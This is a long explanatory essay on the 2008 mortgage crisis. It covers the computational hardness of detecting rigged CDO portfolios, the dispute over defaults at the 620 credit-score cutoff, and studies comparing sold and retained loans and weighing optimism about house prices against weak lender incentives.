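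His model is more realistic than the original in that it allows defaults to depend on common factors such as house prices. But the guarantee is useful only with very large numbers of assets and derivatives. By his formula, with a million derivatives on a million assets and each asset in 100 derivatives, the bound would be better than the simple one only if there were just one lemon. Random graphs usually do much better, but nobody knows an efficient way to certify that a given one does. He leaves CDOs-squared, where rigging can do the most damage, for future work.

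### The standing of the hardness assumption

Arora and colleagues' assumption is about average cases, in which a cluster is planted at random in a random portfolio. The main evidence for it is that the best algorithms fail in the relevant range. *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) measures a graph's density as the logarithm of its average number of links per point, divided by the logarithm of its number of points. The paper's algorithm detects a planted cluster that is denser than the whole graph on this measure.

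They also described a case slightly too hard for their 2010 method. In it, a million points are each linked to about 1,000 others, and 1,000 of the points form a hidden group. Each member has slightly fewer than 32 links within the group, where chance would give one. The extra links are easy to miss because a point's total varies by about 32 anyway. In an October 2026 revision of *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph*, Manurangsi (2016) still lists the method as the best known for approximating the densest group of a given size in an arbitrary graph.

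Researchers have also proved that certain families of algorithms fail. Much of this work concerns low-degree tests, which roughly speaking combine counts of small patterns in a graph, and planted cliques, which are groups of points that are all linked to one another. In a random graph of a million points with half of all possible links, an exhaustive search could detect a planted clique of just over 40 points. But known polynomial-time tests fail for cliques much smaller than 1,000 points, the square root of a million. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (2025) reviews proofs that low-degree tests must fail for these smaller cliques. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) offers faster methods for cliques of around 1,000 points, but not for much smaller ones.

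These proofs are weaker evidence than they once seemed. *Rigorous Low-Degree Implications for Planted Subgraph Detection* (2026) cites recent counterexamples in which low-degree tests fail but another efficient algorithm succeeds, even on noisy data. Most of the proofs also concern ordinary graphs, whereas a portfolio's graph has two sides, so they support Arora and colleagues' assumption partly by analogy.

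Until October 2026, some of the strongest worst-case hardness results for dense subgraphs relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis that month with algorithms that are slightly faster than exponential. Manurangsi had used it to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to finding the densest group of nodes of a given size in every graph. Within two days of the first refutation, he recovered a slightly weaker result from a weaker hypothesis, that no algorithm solves 3SAT with n variables in time 2^(n^(1−γ)) for any fixed γ above zero.

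Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, then proved that this replacement is equivalent to a 1990 hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict. Some other results never depended solely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) derives a limit for a related problem from any one of three assumptions, two of which, about planted cliques and random formulas, concern average cases.

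The refutation does not directly undermine the theorem about derivatives. A worst-case result shows that every fast algorithm fails on some graphs, which may look nothing like a rigged portfolio. But *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that several other hardness assumptions were refuted within a few weeks in October 2026. In *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, Fischer (2026) refuted another, about finding cliques in a generalized kind of graph, almost entirely with AI.

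None of these results finds planted dense subgraphs in the range Arora and colleagues use. Still, much of the evidence for their assumption is that people have looked for a fast algorithm and not found one, which is less reassuring now that AI systems are finding algorithms people missed. Arora and colleagues also chose nearly the strongest version of the assumption that was consistent with the algorithms known at the time, so a modest improvement in those algorithms would reduce the lemon cost they can prove, though not necessarily to zero.

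### Simpler ways to hide a bad loan

Buyers of real CDOs probably never got far enough for the difficulty of the search to matter. The model assumes that buyers can see the whole portfolio, but before 2008 there was no public record of a firm's derivative trades, and a seller that could keep its portfolio secret didn't need a hard mathematical problem to hide bad loans. The magazine version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* notes that the rating agencies used simple simulations and didn't try anything like a search for dense subgraphs.

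The model also assumes that the seller knows which loans are bad, so it doesn't apply to sponsors that skipped their checks. Real sellers tried to assemble diversified pools rather than dealing loans at random. Loan defaults weren't independent either. Arora and colleagues argue that their results still hold with some correlation between defaults, and that buyers can hedge against market-wide movements. But a national fall in house prices would have hurt pools whether or not they were rigged, and it was the larger problem in 2008.

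Size is another difficulty. For CDOs-squared, Arora and colleagues use proportions that would require about 4.6 million classes and 215,000 derivatives if each derivative contained 100 loans. They say most of the effects they describe are already significant with numbers in the thousands, but acknowledge that their parameters are hard to compare with those used in the market.

Some evidence suggests that sellers chose bad assets deliberately. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, an investor betting against mortgages, to pick especially bad ones for a derivative called Abacus. Two European banks lost almost $1 billion on it within months. According to the magazine version, they did not know how Goldman had selected the mortgages. If the allegation was right, the scheme depended on the banks not knowing who had chosen the assets,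 which Goldman could have told them without anyone searching a graph.

Even simpler explanations are that some investors relied on ratings without studying the documents, and that some sellers misreported the loans, which a buyer could not discover from the pattern of the pools. Arora and colleagues say that the usual explanation of the crisis, faulty pricing models, is probably correct. They add that historical data may never show how much buyers lost to hidden rigging, partly because the trades were not public. Their theorem is more useful as a warning about the limits of disclosure. Requiring sellers to publish the contents of every pool would have exposed the crude rigging in the small example, but it might not expose rigging by a seller with a large enough portfolio.

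## The jump in defaults at a credit score of 620

If selling loans makes lenders less careful, loans that are easy to sell should default more often than similar loans that are hard to sell. Similar loans are difficult to find because lenders choose which loans to sell and may know things about them that aren't in the data. Keys and colleagues tried to solve this problem by comparing borrowers with credit scores just above and just below 620, who were almost identical. They argued that loans to borrowers above 620 were easier to sell. Those loans defaulted more often, and economists have disagreed since 2009 about why.

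### How a cutoff can reveal a cause

Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 60 on a test. The recipients will probably earn more later in life than the other applicants, but they were stronger students to begin with. It is fairer to compare applicants who scored 59 with those who scored 60, since little more than luck separated them. If later earnings rise smoothly with test scores and then jump at 60, the scholarship is the likely reason.

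Economists call this method regression discontinuity. The researcher fits one smooth curve to the results below the cutoff and another to those above it, then measures the gap between the curves at the cutoff. The gap shows the scholarship's effect only if nothing else changes at 60. If the university also gave free tutoring to everyone who scored 60 or more, the jump in earnings could come from either. Applicants must also be unable to push their scores over the cutoff, or the most determined ones would cluster just above it.

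In the mortgage study, the outcome is default and the supposed cause is that loans became easier to sell at a score of 620. Whether they did is disputed, whereas anyone can see who won a scholarship.

### More loans and more defaults

The FICO credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to miss a payment, or worse, in the next two years, based on their credit history but not their income or assets. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, told lenders to treat scores below 620 as a warning. According to Keys and colleagues, private investors in subprime mortgages later used the same cutoff in deciding which loans to buy. A lender was then more likely to be left holding a loan if the applicant scored 619 rather than 620, and so had more reason to look into things the score missed.

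They tested this on more than a million home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006, from a database covering over 90% of securitized subprime loans. Their main sample was low-documentation loans, where soft information should matter most because the borrowers gave no proof of income. In their 2008 draft, the number of these loans roughly doubled at 620, rising by 73% to 193% depending on the year. Interest rates and neighborhood incomes barely changed. Among loans made in 2005, interest rates differed by about 0.09 percentage points across the line. Median income in the borrowers' zip codes differed by $197, on an average of $47,390.

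Loans to borrowers with scores just above the 620 line defaulted more often than loans to those just below it, although a higher score should mean slightly fewer defaults. The default rate rose at the line by 2.3 percentage points for loans made in 2005, against an average rate of 7.8%, and by 4.4 points for loans made in 2006, against an average of 15.5%. Over the whole period, Keys and colleagues put the difference at about 20%, or roughly one percentage point.

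Weaker screening at 620 would produce both the jump in loans and the jump in defaults. Suppose 1,000 people apply at 619 and 1,000 at 620, and 100 in each group would default if they got a loan. At 620 the lender approves everyone, and 10% of the 1,000 loans default. At 619 it phones employers, asks about gaps in the paperwork, and turns away 500 applicants, including 60 of the 100 who would default. Of the 500 loans it makes, 40 default, or 8%. The lender makes twice as many loans at 620 and their default rate is 25% higher, even though the two groups of applicants were equally risky.

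Keys and colleagues checked several other explanations. A lender might screen everyone equally but keep its best loans and sell the rest, so the researchers looked separately at independent lenders, which kept no loans. Loans from these lenders were still about 15% less likely to default just below 620 than just above it. Borrowers would also have had trouble raising their scores past 620, because raising a score usually takes three to six months.

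The number of loans with full documentation also roughly doubled, but at a score of 600 instead of 620, and the default rate did not change there. This fits the idea that lenders were cutting back on soft information, which matters less when a borrower has already proved income and assets. In the published article, Keys and colleagues concluded that securitization as practiced had weakened subprime lenders' incentives to screen.

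### Instructions from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Bubb and Kaufman offer the main rival explanation in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (first circulated in 2009, revised in 2011 and published in 2014). They agree that lenders screened less above 620, but argue that lenders were following instructions unrelated to how easily a particular loan would sell.

In 1995, Freddie Mac sent lenders a letter sorting borrowers into three groups by credit score. It asked for a basic review of credit history for borrowers above 660, a fuller one for those between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed review" for those below 620. Fannie Mae set similar rules in 1997. Neither company refused to buy loans to borrowers below 620, but lenders that sold to them had to follow the rules by contract and could lose the business if they didn't.

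The two companies also built the cutoffs into the software that most lenders used to approve loans. An applicant at 619 was more likely than one at 620 to get a result of "refer", which sent the file to an employee who could ask for more information or an interview. Lenders also used this software for loans they meant to keep or to sell to private buyers. These instructions correspond to the free tutoring in the scholarship example. They changed at the same score as the supposed ease of sale, so either could have caused the jump in defaults.

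Bubb and Kaufman also show why even a lender that keeps every loan might want a cutoff. Investigating an applicant has a fixed cost, so it is worthwhile only for applicants who are risky enough. In their model, a borrower who defaults repays nothing, and the lender should investigate when

chance of default > cost of investigating / chance of exposing a future defaulter,

with the cost measured as a fraction of the loan. If an investigation costs 0.5 for every 100 lent and exposes half of future defaulters, the lender should investigate applicants with more than a 1% chance of default. Among applicants just riskier than that, it weeds out half of the future defaulters, and about 0.5% of its loans default. Among applicants just safer, it doesn't investigate and 1% default. The default rate jumps at the line even though the lender never sells a loan.

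### How many loans sold, or what share?

Bubb and Kaufman also doubt that loans became easier to sell at 620. The main database that Keys and colleagues used contained only securitized loans. It could show how many loans lenders had sold at each score, but not what share of their loans they had sold.

Suppose the lender in the earlier example sells 90% of its loans at both scores. It sells 450 loans at 619 and 900 at 620, so the number sold doubles even though a loan is equally likely to be sold at either score. The number it keeps also doubles, from 50 to 100. Bubb and Kaufman tried the original method on loans that lenders had kept, and found that the number of these loans rose by about 41% at 620 and their default rate by 6.5 percentage points. By the original method's reasoning, these increases would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

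Their own test used a database covering over half of outstanding US mortgages, including both loans that lenders sold and loans they kept. The table gives their estimates of what happened at 620. Default here means falling at least 61 days behind within three years, or within 18 months for loans made in 2008–09. Conforming loans are small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and jumbo loans are too large. Federal agencies insure FHA and VA loans.

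| Loans | Rise in number at 620 | Default rate just below and just above | Share sold just below and just above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 2003–07 | 36% | 23.2%, 26.5% | 93.5%, 92.9% |
| Jumbo, 2003–07 | 84% | 31.2%, 34.6% | 80.7%, 82.7% |
| Low-documentation, 2003–07 | 54% | 22.4%, 30.3% | 91.7%, 90.8% |
| All, 2008–09 | 45% | 13.4%, 14.1% | 97.4%, 97.6% |
| FHA and VA, 2008–09 | 40% | 13.4%, 14.3% | 99.9%, 100% |

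Lending and defaults jumped in every group, but the share sold rose noticeably only for jumbo loans. Lenders sold practically all FHA and VA loans on both sides of the line, so an easier sale can't explain why they made 40% more of these loans at 620. However, unusually many of the borrowers had scores of exactly 620. Bubb and Kaufman suggest that some people waited to apply until they reached the line. If so, borrowers on either side of it were not quite alike.

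Neither explanation easily accounts for how the jump grew over time. It grew during the private securitization boom but was largest in 2009 and 2010, when private securitization had almost stopped, so private buyers can't have been the only cause. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had both issued their instructions by 1997, yet the number of loans made between 1997 and 2000 rose by only about 6% at 620. If the instructions were the whole explanation, that early jump should have been larger, unless lenders took years to apply them fully.

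### The dispute over pooling

Keys and colleagues replied in a 2010 paper, *620 FICO, Take II*. According to Bubb and Kaufman's *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), the reply mainly argued that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly combined two separate markets. On this view, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought prime loans and did not use 620 as a cutoff, while private investors bought subprime loans and used the cutoff only for those with low documentation. Combining the two markets could hide a real change. If a quarter of all loans were in the private market, a rise of five percentage points in the share of those loans sold would look like a rise of little more than one point overall.

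In the reply's analysis of low-documentation loans in the private market, the share sold rose at 620 from about 72% to 77%, and the default rate rose from about 35% to 42%. But to calculate the share sold in each market, Keys and colleagues had to assign a market to the loans that lenders kept, which had no buyer to identify it. One of their methods assigned all these loans to the private market, and another estimated each loan's likely buyer from its characteristics.

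In their rejoinder, Bubb and Kaufman argued that the two markets were not separate. They found that 18% of the conforming loans made in 2003–07 had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private securitizers at another. Six months after the loans were made, the two companies owned 56% of the conforming loans with scores from 600 to 619, and private securitizers owned 35%. Among loans the two companies had bought, defaults also jumped at 620, by 3.2 percentage points from 16.8%.

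The reply had found no such jump in the same database. Bubb and Kaufman couldn't reproduce that result, and they say they asked for the reply's code but didn't receive it. This part of the dispute is factual, and someone with the data and both sets of code could check it.

They also objected to studying low-documentation loans separately, because deciding whether to ask for documents is part of screening. The share of loans with low documentation jumps at 620. Some risky borrowers who would have had to prove their income at 619 can probably avoid it at 620, which raises the default rate among low-documentation loans. These loans defaulted less often than full-documentation loans just below 620 (22% against 25%) but more often just above it (30% against 26%). The objection casts more doubt on the size of the original estimate than on its direction, since letting risky borrowers skip the paperwork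 also means screening them less.

### Time to sale and the size of the effect

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, the published successor to the reply, studied prime and subprime loans, including ones that banks had kept. They located the effect in low-documentation subprime loans and attributed it to both the share of loans sold and the time a sale took. A slow sale can give a lender more reason to check the borrower, because missed payments while the lender still owns the loan may make it harder to sell.

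Researchers also dispute how much faster loans with scores above 620 sold. The 2010 reply put the difference at 1.9 months for privately securitized, low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman report that its authors later corrected this to 1.1 months, and that they themselves got 0.6 when they tried to reproduce it. For conforming loans as a whole, Bubb and Kaufman found practically no difference.

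They also think the changes in how easily loans could be sold were too small to explain the jump in defaults. One lender in the reply sold over 90% of its loans with credit scores just below 620. At 620, the share sold rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the default rate rose by 10 points, from about 12%.

The screening condition, under which a lender checks only if its share of the saving covers the cost, gives this objection some support. In the reply's main sample, lenders kept about 28% of loans just below 620 and 23% just above, so their stake fell by about a fifth. A change that small would stop a lender from checking only if the check had barely been worth making, which seems unlikely for most lenders.

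But the share of loans sold may understate how hard it was to sell loans below 620. A lender that fears it won't be able to sell a loan may refuse to make it, so the loan never counts as unsold. A lender that relies on short-term credit, as New Century did, may also worry about even a few unsold loans.

Laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey seemed to offer a way to tell the explanations apart. Georgia adopted a strict law in 2002 and New Jersey did so in 2003, and both states soon weakened them. While Georgia's original law was in force, rating agencies refused to grade securities that included the state's loans. If private buyers caused the cutoff, the differences at 620 should have shrunk while the laws were in force and returned afterwards. Keys and colleagues found that the jump in the number of securitized loans shrank by about 95%.

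But defaults did not follow the predicted pattern. Without the strict laws, the default rate in these states did not jump at 620, and while the laws were in force, it was lower just above 620 than just below. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws also restricted risky lending directly. When they compared the two states with their neighbors, they found no sign that the laws had reduced the share of loans sold. The episode therefore gives little support to the original explanation.

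### Three extra days below the line

Adelino, Wei and Zhao (2025), in *Screen More, Sell Later*, looked for the screening itself by measuring the number of days between a borrower's application and the lender's final action on it. Their sample was about 8.5 million privately securitized loans from 2002 to 2007, and the average was 29 days. Among low-documentation loans in the Alt-A category, which is generally less risky than subprime, loans just below 620 took about three days longer than loans just above. For low-documentation subprime loans, the difference was about one day. Among fully documented loans, they found no difference for Alt-A loans and a difference of about 0.2 days for subprime ones.

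Processing time is an imperfect measure of effort, since a borrower who is busy selling another house can also cause a delay. But across the whole sample, loans that took longer to process defaulted less often, after Adelino and colleagues controlled for the recorded features of the loan and borrower. This is some of the most direct evidence that lenders worked harder on applicants below 620.

The jump in defaults doesn't show why lenders spent longer on loans just below 620. They would have done so whether they feared being left with the loans or were following Freddie Mac's letter. The data also contain only securitized loans, so they can't show whether the share of loans sold changed at 620.

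The small differences for fully documented loans fit the original explanation somewhat better, because Freddie Mac sorted borrowers by score, not paperwork, in its letter. The separate cutoff at 600 for fully documented loans in the private market also fits that explanation better. But Bubb and Kaufman found that both lending and defaults jumped at 620 among fully documented loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought. Perhaps the two companies' rules mattered most for the loans they bought, and private buyers' preferences mattered more for the rest.

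### Evidence that could settle the cause

Both sides accept that applicants at 619 and 620 were nearly alike, that lenders screened the ones at 620 less, and that more of the resulting loans defaulted. They also agree that the number 620 goes back to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They disagree about whether loans at 620 became easier to sell before or after lenders screened them less.

Bubb and Kaufman argue that closer screening below 620 could have made those loans harder to sell, because the lender then knew more about them than buyers did. This is the adverse selection problem in Vanasco's model. A rise of two to five percentage points in the share of loans sold at 620 would be consistent with screening affecting sales or the reverse.

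The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If easier sales weakened screening, making lenders keep more of the risk should help. If lenders were following instructions, the jump at 620 is little evidence for or against risk retention, but it suggests that two large buyers could use contracts, monitoring and software to influence how lenders across the industry checked borrowers. A company that hires many AI agents might have similar influence over them.

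Records of what private buyers bid for loans at 619 and 620 would show directly whether the line affected a sale. Another test would be a buyer that moved its cutoff, say from 620 to 640, while the lender's approval software stayed the same. If the jump in defaults moved too, the buyer was probably the cause. If a lender kept all its loans and used neither company's rules or software, any jump at 620 would need a different explanation.

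Even a clear change in buyers' demand at 620 would not prove that moral hazard caused the jump in defaults. If investors were more willing to fund loans at 620, a lender whose interests matched theirs exactly would still lend to riskier people there, and defaults would rise without any moral hazard. Records of rejected applications, with the reasons for each rejection, could help distinguish this effect of investor demand from careless screening.

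None of this evidence would show how much securitization contributed to the crisis as a whole, because comparing neighboring scores can't show how carefully lenders would have screened everyone if they had kept all their loans. Some later tests don't use the cutoff. For example, in *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, Choi and Kim (2020) found that lenders spent longer on applications for large loans after the market for those loans collapsed in late 2007.

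## Comparisons of sold and retained loans, and the case for mistaken optimism

Other economists have tested whether selling loans also weakened screening of borrowers far from the 620 cutoff. They compared banks with each other, neighborhoods with each other, and the loans a bank sold with the ones it kept. The comparison of sold and kept loans is the easiest to misread, although it looks like the most direct test. Some economists doubt that incentives were the main problem and think instead that lenders and investors were wrong about house prices.

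### Banks stuck with loans they meant to sell

In mid-2007 the market for mortgages froze, and banks that had made loans in order to sell them had to keep many of them. *Originate-to-Distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam, 2010) uses this event to test whether these banks had screened the loans they meant to sell as carefully as other banks screened the loans they meant to keep. If they had, the loans they were left with should not have defaulted unusually often.

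From late 2006, US banks with sizable mortgage sales had to report each quarter how many home loans they made for resale. Purnanandam measured these loans as a share of each bank's mortgage holdings before the market froze, then tracked the bank's mortgage losses until early 2008. Mortgage write-off rates started at similar levels in the thirds of banks with the highest and lowest shares, but rose about fivefold in the highest third and two- to threefold in the lowest. Across all the banks, a share one standard deviation higher was associated with a default rate about 11% higher, such as 2.2% instead of 2.0%. The extra write-offs came mainly from banks that could not sell the loans they had made for resale.

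Banks that made loans for resale might have lent to riskier people or in worse housing markets. Purnanandam therefore paired 180 of them with banks of similar size that sold fewer loans, lent mainly in the same state, and had borrowers with similar incomes and loan-to-income ratios. The effect was larger among these pairs. An increase of one standard deviation in lending for resale was associated with a default rate 0.45 percentage points higher, about a third of the typical rate.

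He also found that banks that made many loans for resale charged more uniform interest rates to borrowers who looked alike on paper. A bank that investigates its applicants will learn things that aren't in the file, so it should charge such borrowers different rates. The link between lending for resale and defaults was also stronger at banks with less capital, as one would expect from Holmstrom and Tirole's model of monitors.

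This is fairly good evidence that weak screening extended well beyond borrowers near 620. But Purnanandam did not match the banks on credit scores, so some of the difference could still come from risks that were visible in the loan files. His sample also covers only commercial banks, which leaves out independent lenders like New Century. And buyers in 2007 probably turned down the worst loans first, so some banks may have been stuck with loans because the loans were bad.

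### Why one bank's unsold loans did worse

*Securitization and Loan Performance* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) covers all 721,767 home loans that a large national mortgage bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. The bank sold 89% of them. By early 2009, 28.2% of the sold loans had fallen at least 60 days behind, compared with 32.9% of the loans it kept. At first sight, this suggests that selling loans did no harm.

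But the prospect of selling a loan affects how carefully a bank checks the applicant. The sale itself happens after the bank has made the loan, and buyers can reject loans that have gone wrong in the meantime. The table shows a hypothetical bank that checks easy-to-sell loans less carefully, so 20% of them default, compared with 15% of its hard-to-sell loans.

| Loans | Defaults among all loans made | Defaults among loans sold | Defaults among loans kept |
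|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to sell | 200 of 1,000 | 160 of 900 | 40 of 100 |
| Hard to sell | 150 of 1,000 | 70 of 600 | 80 of 400 |
| Total | 350 of 2,000 | 230 of 1,500 | 120 of 500 |

In total, 15% of the sold loans default, compared with 24% of the kept ones, even though the prospect of a sale made the bank careless. The careless lending raises defaults in both groups, but buyers choose the better loans and leave the bank with the worst.

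Buyers could know more than the bank because they decided later. Sales to private investors took about 60 days on average. By then a borrower might have missed a payment or local house prices might have fallen, and a buyer could order a new credit report. Some contracts also let buyers return loans that went bad soon after the bank made them. The bank wanted to sell as much as it could, and it had little soft information to exploit because brokers had brought in 90% of its loans.

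Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation. After they controlled for the information in the loan files, loans that were more likely to be sold were still less likely to become delinquent, especially among brokered loans. More than half of this relationship disappeared once they accounted for loans that became delinquent within six months, which were only about 5% of the total. Changes in local house prices explained the rest. When prices fell by ten percentage points in the six months after the bank made a loan, the loan's chance of being sold dropped by about five points. The pattern for brokered loans also held among loans made before June 2007, so the sudden loss of buyers that year was not the main cause.

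The one exception in the raw figures was fully documented loans that the bank made without a broker. Of these, 13.7% of the sold loans became delinquent, compared with 10.2% of the kept ones. A bank that knew its borrowers and kept the better loans would produce such a gap, but this one disappeared once Jiang and colleagues controlled for the recorded differences between the loans.

Their evidence that the prospect of a sale weakened screening relies on jumps at credit scores of 620 and 660, so much of the dispute over cutoffs also applies to it. They also had no data on the prices buyers paid. Still, they showed that higher defaults among loans that lenders kept are not evidence against moral hazard.

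### More lending where incomes lagged

*The Consequences of Mortgage Credit Expansion* (Mian and Sufi, 2009) compared ZIP codes within the same county, so that a county's general prosperity would not distort the results. Subprime ZIP codes were the quarter with the largest shares of residents with low credit scores, and prime ZIP codes were the quarter with the smallest. From 2002 to 2005, the number of home-purchase mortgages grew by almost 35 percentage points more in subprime ZIP codes than in prime ones. But incomes and other kinds of consumer debt grew more slowly in the subprime ZIP codes, so better job prospects can't easily explain the boom in mortgages.

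Over the same three years, the share of new mortgages that lenders sold to private buyers within a year rose from 30% to almost 60%. In areas where lenders sold an extra five percentage points of their loans directly into securitization pools, the default rate later rose by about 1.8 points more. Where they sold an extra five points to their own affiliates, it rose by about 1.2 points less. Default rates also rose less where lenders sold more loans to commercial banks.

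This contrast fits moral hazard, because affiliates share the lender's interests and commercial banks know how to judge a loan. But lenders did not choose at random where to sell more loans, and Mian and Sufi had no interest rate data, which might have shown whether investors were paid for the extra risk. They called lenders' moral hazard "a main culprit" for the crisis in their 2008 draft, but described the evidence for it as suggestive in the published article.

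They also tested whether optimism about house prices could explain the lending by itself. In cities with plenty of land to build on, such as Wichita, Kansas, builders meet demand by building more houses, so prices can't stay far above construction costs. Prices in these cities rose roughly in line with inflation, and lenders had little reason to expect a boom. Even so, mortgage lending grew faster in the areas where more residents had low credit scores, and defaults later rose more in those areas. Where the share of these residents was ten percentage points higher, lending grew about 3 percentage points a year faster, compared with 4.7 points in the full sample.

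This makes it unlikely that optimism about local prices was the only cause. Lenders or investors might still have been optimistic in a cruder way, assuming that what was happening in Los Angeles would also happen in Wichita, a possibility Mian and Sufi acknowledge. Investors who bought slices of a national pool might not have considered individual cities at all.

Other economists dispute the pattern. Manuel Adelino, Antoinette Schoar and Felipe Severino used incomes from mortgage applications instead of tax records, and did not find that credit had moved toward areas with falling relative incomes. Mian and Sufi replied that applicants' incomes had been fraudulently overstated, according to Equitable Growth's *Mortgage fraud, income growth, and credit supply*. Mian and Sufi later found that people in the bottom 40% of credit scores accounted for most of the defaults from 2007 to 2010, according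 to Equitable Growth's *The continuing investigation into the U.S. housing bubble*.

### Corporate loans that did no worse when securitized

Banks also sold large corporate loans to investors through collateralized loan obligations (CLOs), which pool the loans and issue tranches against them. If banks always sell their worse loans, the loans in CLOs should have done worse than others. *Securitization without Adverse Selection* (Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina, 2012) compared them with similar loans that the same banks had arranged but no CLO had bought, using market prices, credit ratings and other measures over the two years after each loan began.

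Securitized loans made before 2005 did no worse than loans that were not securitized. For loans made from 2005 to 2007, the results depended on the sample. In one sample, built from the later holdings of 277 CLOs, securitized loans were 12 percentage points more likely to be downgraded within two years; the overall chance was 25%. In a second sample, based on who owned the loans near the start, securitized loans were no more likely to be downgraded. Benmelech and colleagues also checked the loans that came from the bank arranging the CLO. That bank had an obvious chance to unload its worst loans. They reported in an earlier draft that these loans did worse, but found no such effect in the published version.

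They attribute the difference from mortgages to the way banks make corporate loans. Several lenders share each loan, and the lead bank, which arranges it, typically keeps part of it (27% on average in earlier research). The loans are also much bigger, averaging $522 million, so it makes sense to spend more on checking them. Suppose a check cuts the chance of default by one percentage point and a default costs 40% of the loan. A lead bank with a 27% share would save about $560,000 on the average corporate loan, while a lender with the same share of a $170,000 mortgage would save $184. A rule that gave mortgage lenders the same stake might therefore do much less good.

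Like the comparison in the mortgage bank's records, this one can't show whether the prospect of selling made banks less careful with all their loans. The loans that CLOs didn't buy were mostly ones that banks had shared with other investors, such as hedge funds and insurers. Benmelech and colleagues acknowledge that all risky corporate loans of the period may have been worse than people thought. They also note that the shares of loans that lead banks kept fell sharply between 2004 and 2007, around the time the few signs of trouble appeared. They do show that a long chain of buyers doesn't always end up with the worst loans. However, Foley-Fisher, Gorton and Verani (2024) argue in *Adverse Selection Dynamics in Privately-Produced Safe Debt Markets* that trading in CLO securities can suffer from adverse selection in some economic conditions.

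### The case for mistaken optimism

*Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) argues that borrowers and investors behaved sensibly given their beliefs about house prices, which turned out to be far too optimistic. When prices are rising, lending to even a badly chosen borrower is fairly safe. If someone owes $180,000 on a $200,000 house and loses her job after its value has risen to $220,000, she can sell it and repay the loan in full. If the house is worth only $160,000, the lender loses at least $20,000. An investor who was confident that prices would rise had little reason to care whether anyone had checked the borrower's employment.

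Foote and colleagues reject the popular story that financial insiders deceived borrowers and investors. If insiders had known that the loans were bad, they would have kept their own exposure small, yet many of them lost heavily. Jiang and colleagues point out that the banks blamed for passing bad loans to investors also suffered the largest losses of any financial institutions.

These losses are harder to reconcile with deliberate deception than with moral hazard. A bank could have knowingly made careless loans, expecting to sell them within two months, and been left holding them when buyers disappeared. It would have been too optimistic about finding buyers, but not necessarily about house prices. Employees could also have collected bonuses for years on loans that later ruined the firm.

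Bankers' own home purchases are a cleaner test of their beliefs, because no bonus would reward them for overpaying for a house. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases and sales of midlevel managers who worked in securitization. In 2004–06, anyone who saw the crash coming had good reason to sell, or at least to delay buying. On average, these managers did neither, and some groups were especially aggressive in buying more property.

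This is strong evidence that the typical manager didn't expect a housing crash. It is weaker evidence on whether managers knew that lenders were cutting corners, because they could have known about the careless lending and thought rising prices would cover the losses. Brokers and loan officers, who dealt with the applicants, may have known more. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an explanation based on incentives also needs to include beliefs, which is a more modest claim than that incentives didn't matter.

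Foote and colleagues go further, arguing that the structure of the mortgage market and its financial innovations explain the false beliefs no better than they explain the Dutch tulip bubble of the 1630s. They may be right about where the optimism came from, but optimism that came from outside the market could still do more damage where lenders had little reason to check.

### How optimism and weak incentives combine

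Selling part of a loan and being optimistic about house prices can together stop a lender from screening, even when neither would do so alone. In the earlier example, a check costs 0.5 per loan and saves 1.2 when each default costs 40. A lender that keeps only 60% of the loan saves 0.72, so it still checks. A lender that keeps the whole loan but expects to lose only 20 per default, because it thinks house prices will rise, expects to save 0.6 and also checks. A lender that keeps 60% and expects to lose 20 per default expects to save only 0.36, so it stops checking.

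A lender optimistic enough to expect a loss of less than about 17 per default won't check, even if it keeps the whole loan. Risk retention can't fix this, because it only increases the lender's share of losses that the lender doesn't expect. The same limit would apply to AI agents that overlook the same faults because they run on the same model.

Securitization can also increase the effect of optimism on lending. A lender that doubts house prices will keep rising can still make a risky loan if it can sell the loan to someone who expects them to. The extra lending may then push prices up and make the optimists seem right. Mian and Sufi suspect this kind of feedback because the effects they found were smaller in cities where prices stayed flat.

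Because the two causes interact, there is no single correct way to divide the blame between them. The studies also measure different things. Purnanandam compared banks that faced the same national fall in house prices, so his method removes the effect of any optimism they all shared. Write-offs doubled or tripled even at the banks that sold the fewest loans. If write-offs at both groups started at 1, they rose by about 4 at the heavy sellers and by 1 to 2 at the light ones, so a quarter to half of the heavy sellers' increase had nothing to do with how much more they sold. The rest is at most a rough upper limit on the effect of lending for resale, since the two groups also differed in other ways.

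Mian and Sufi estimate that a greater supply of credit to subprime areas can account for about 41% of the differences within counties in how much defaults rose, and about 21% of the differences in how fast lending grew. These percentages don't measure how much of the national crash the credit supply caused. They also cover every reason lenders might have offered more credit, including investors' misjudgment of the risk, so some of the 41% may be due to optimism. The studies of a single mortgage bank's records and of securitization managers' homes can't provide a national estimate either.

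On this evidence, the general belief that house prices would keep rising better explains why defaults rose almost everywhere, including at banks that kept most of their loans. Weak incentives do more to explain why some lenders did so much worse than others in the same market. Fixing only the incentives would probably have made the worst lenders more careful without preventing a crash.

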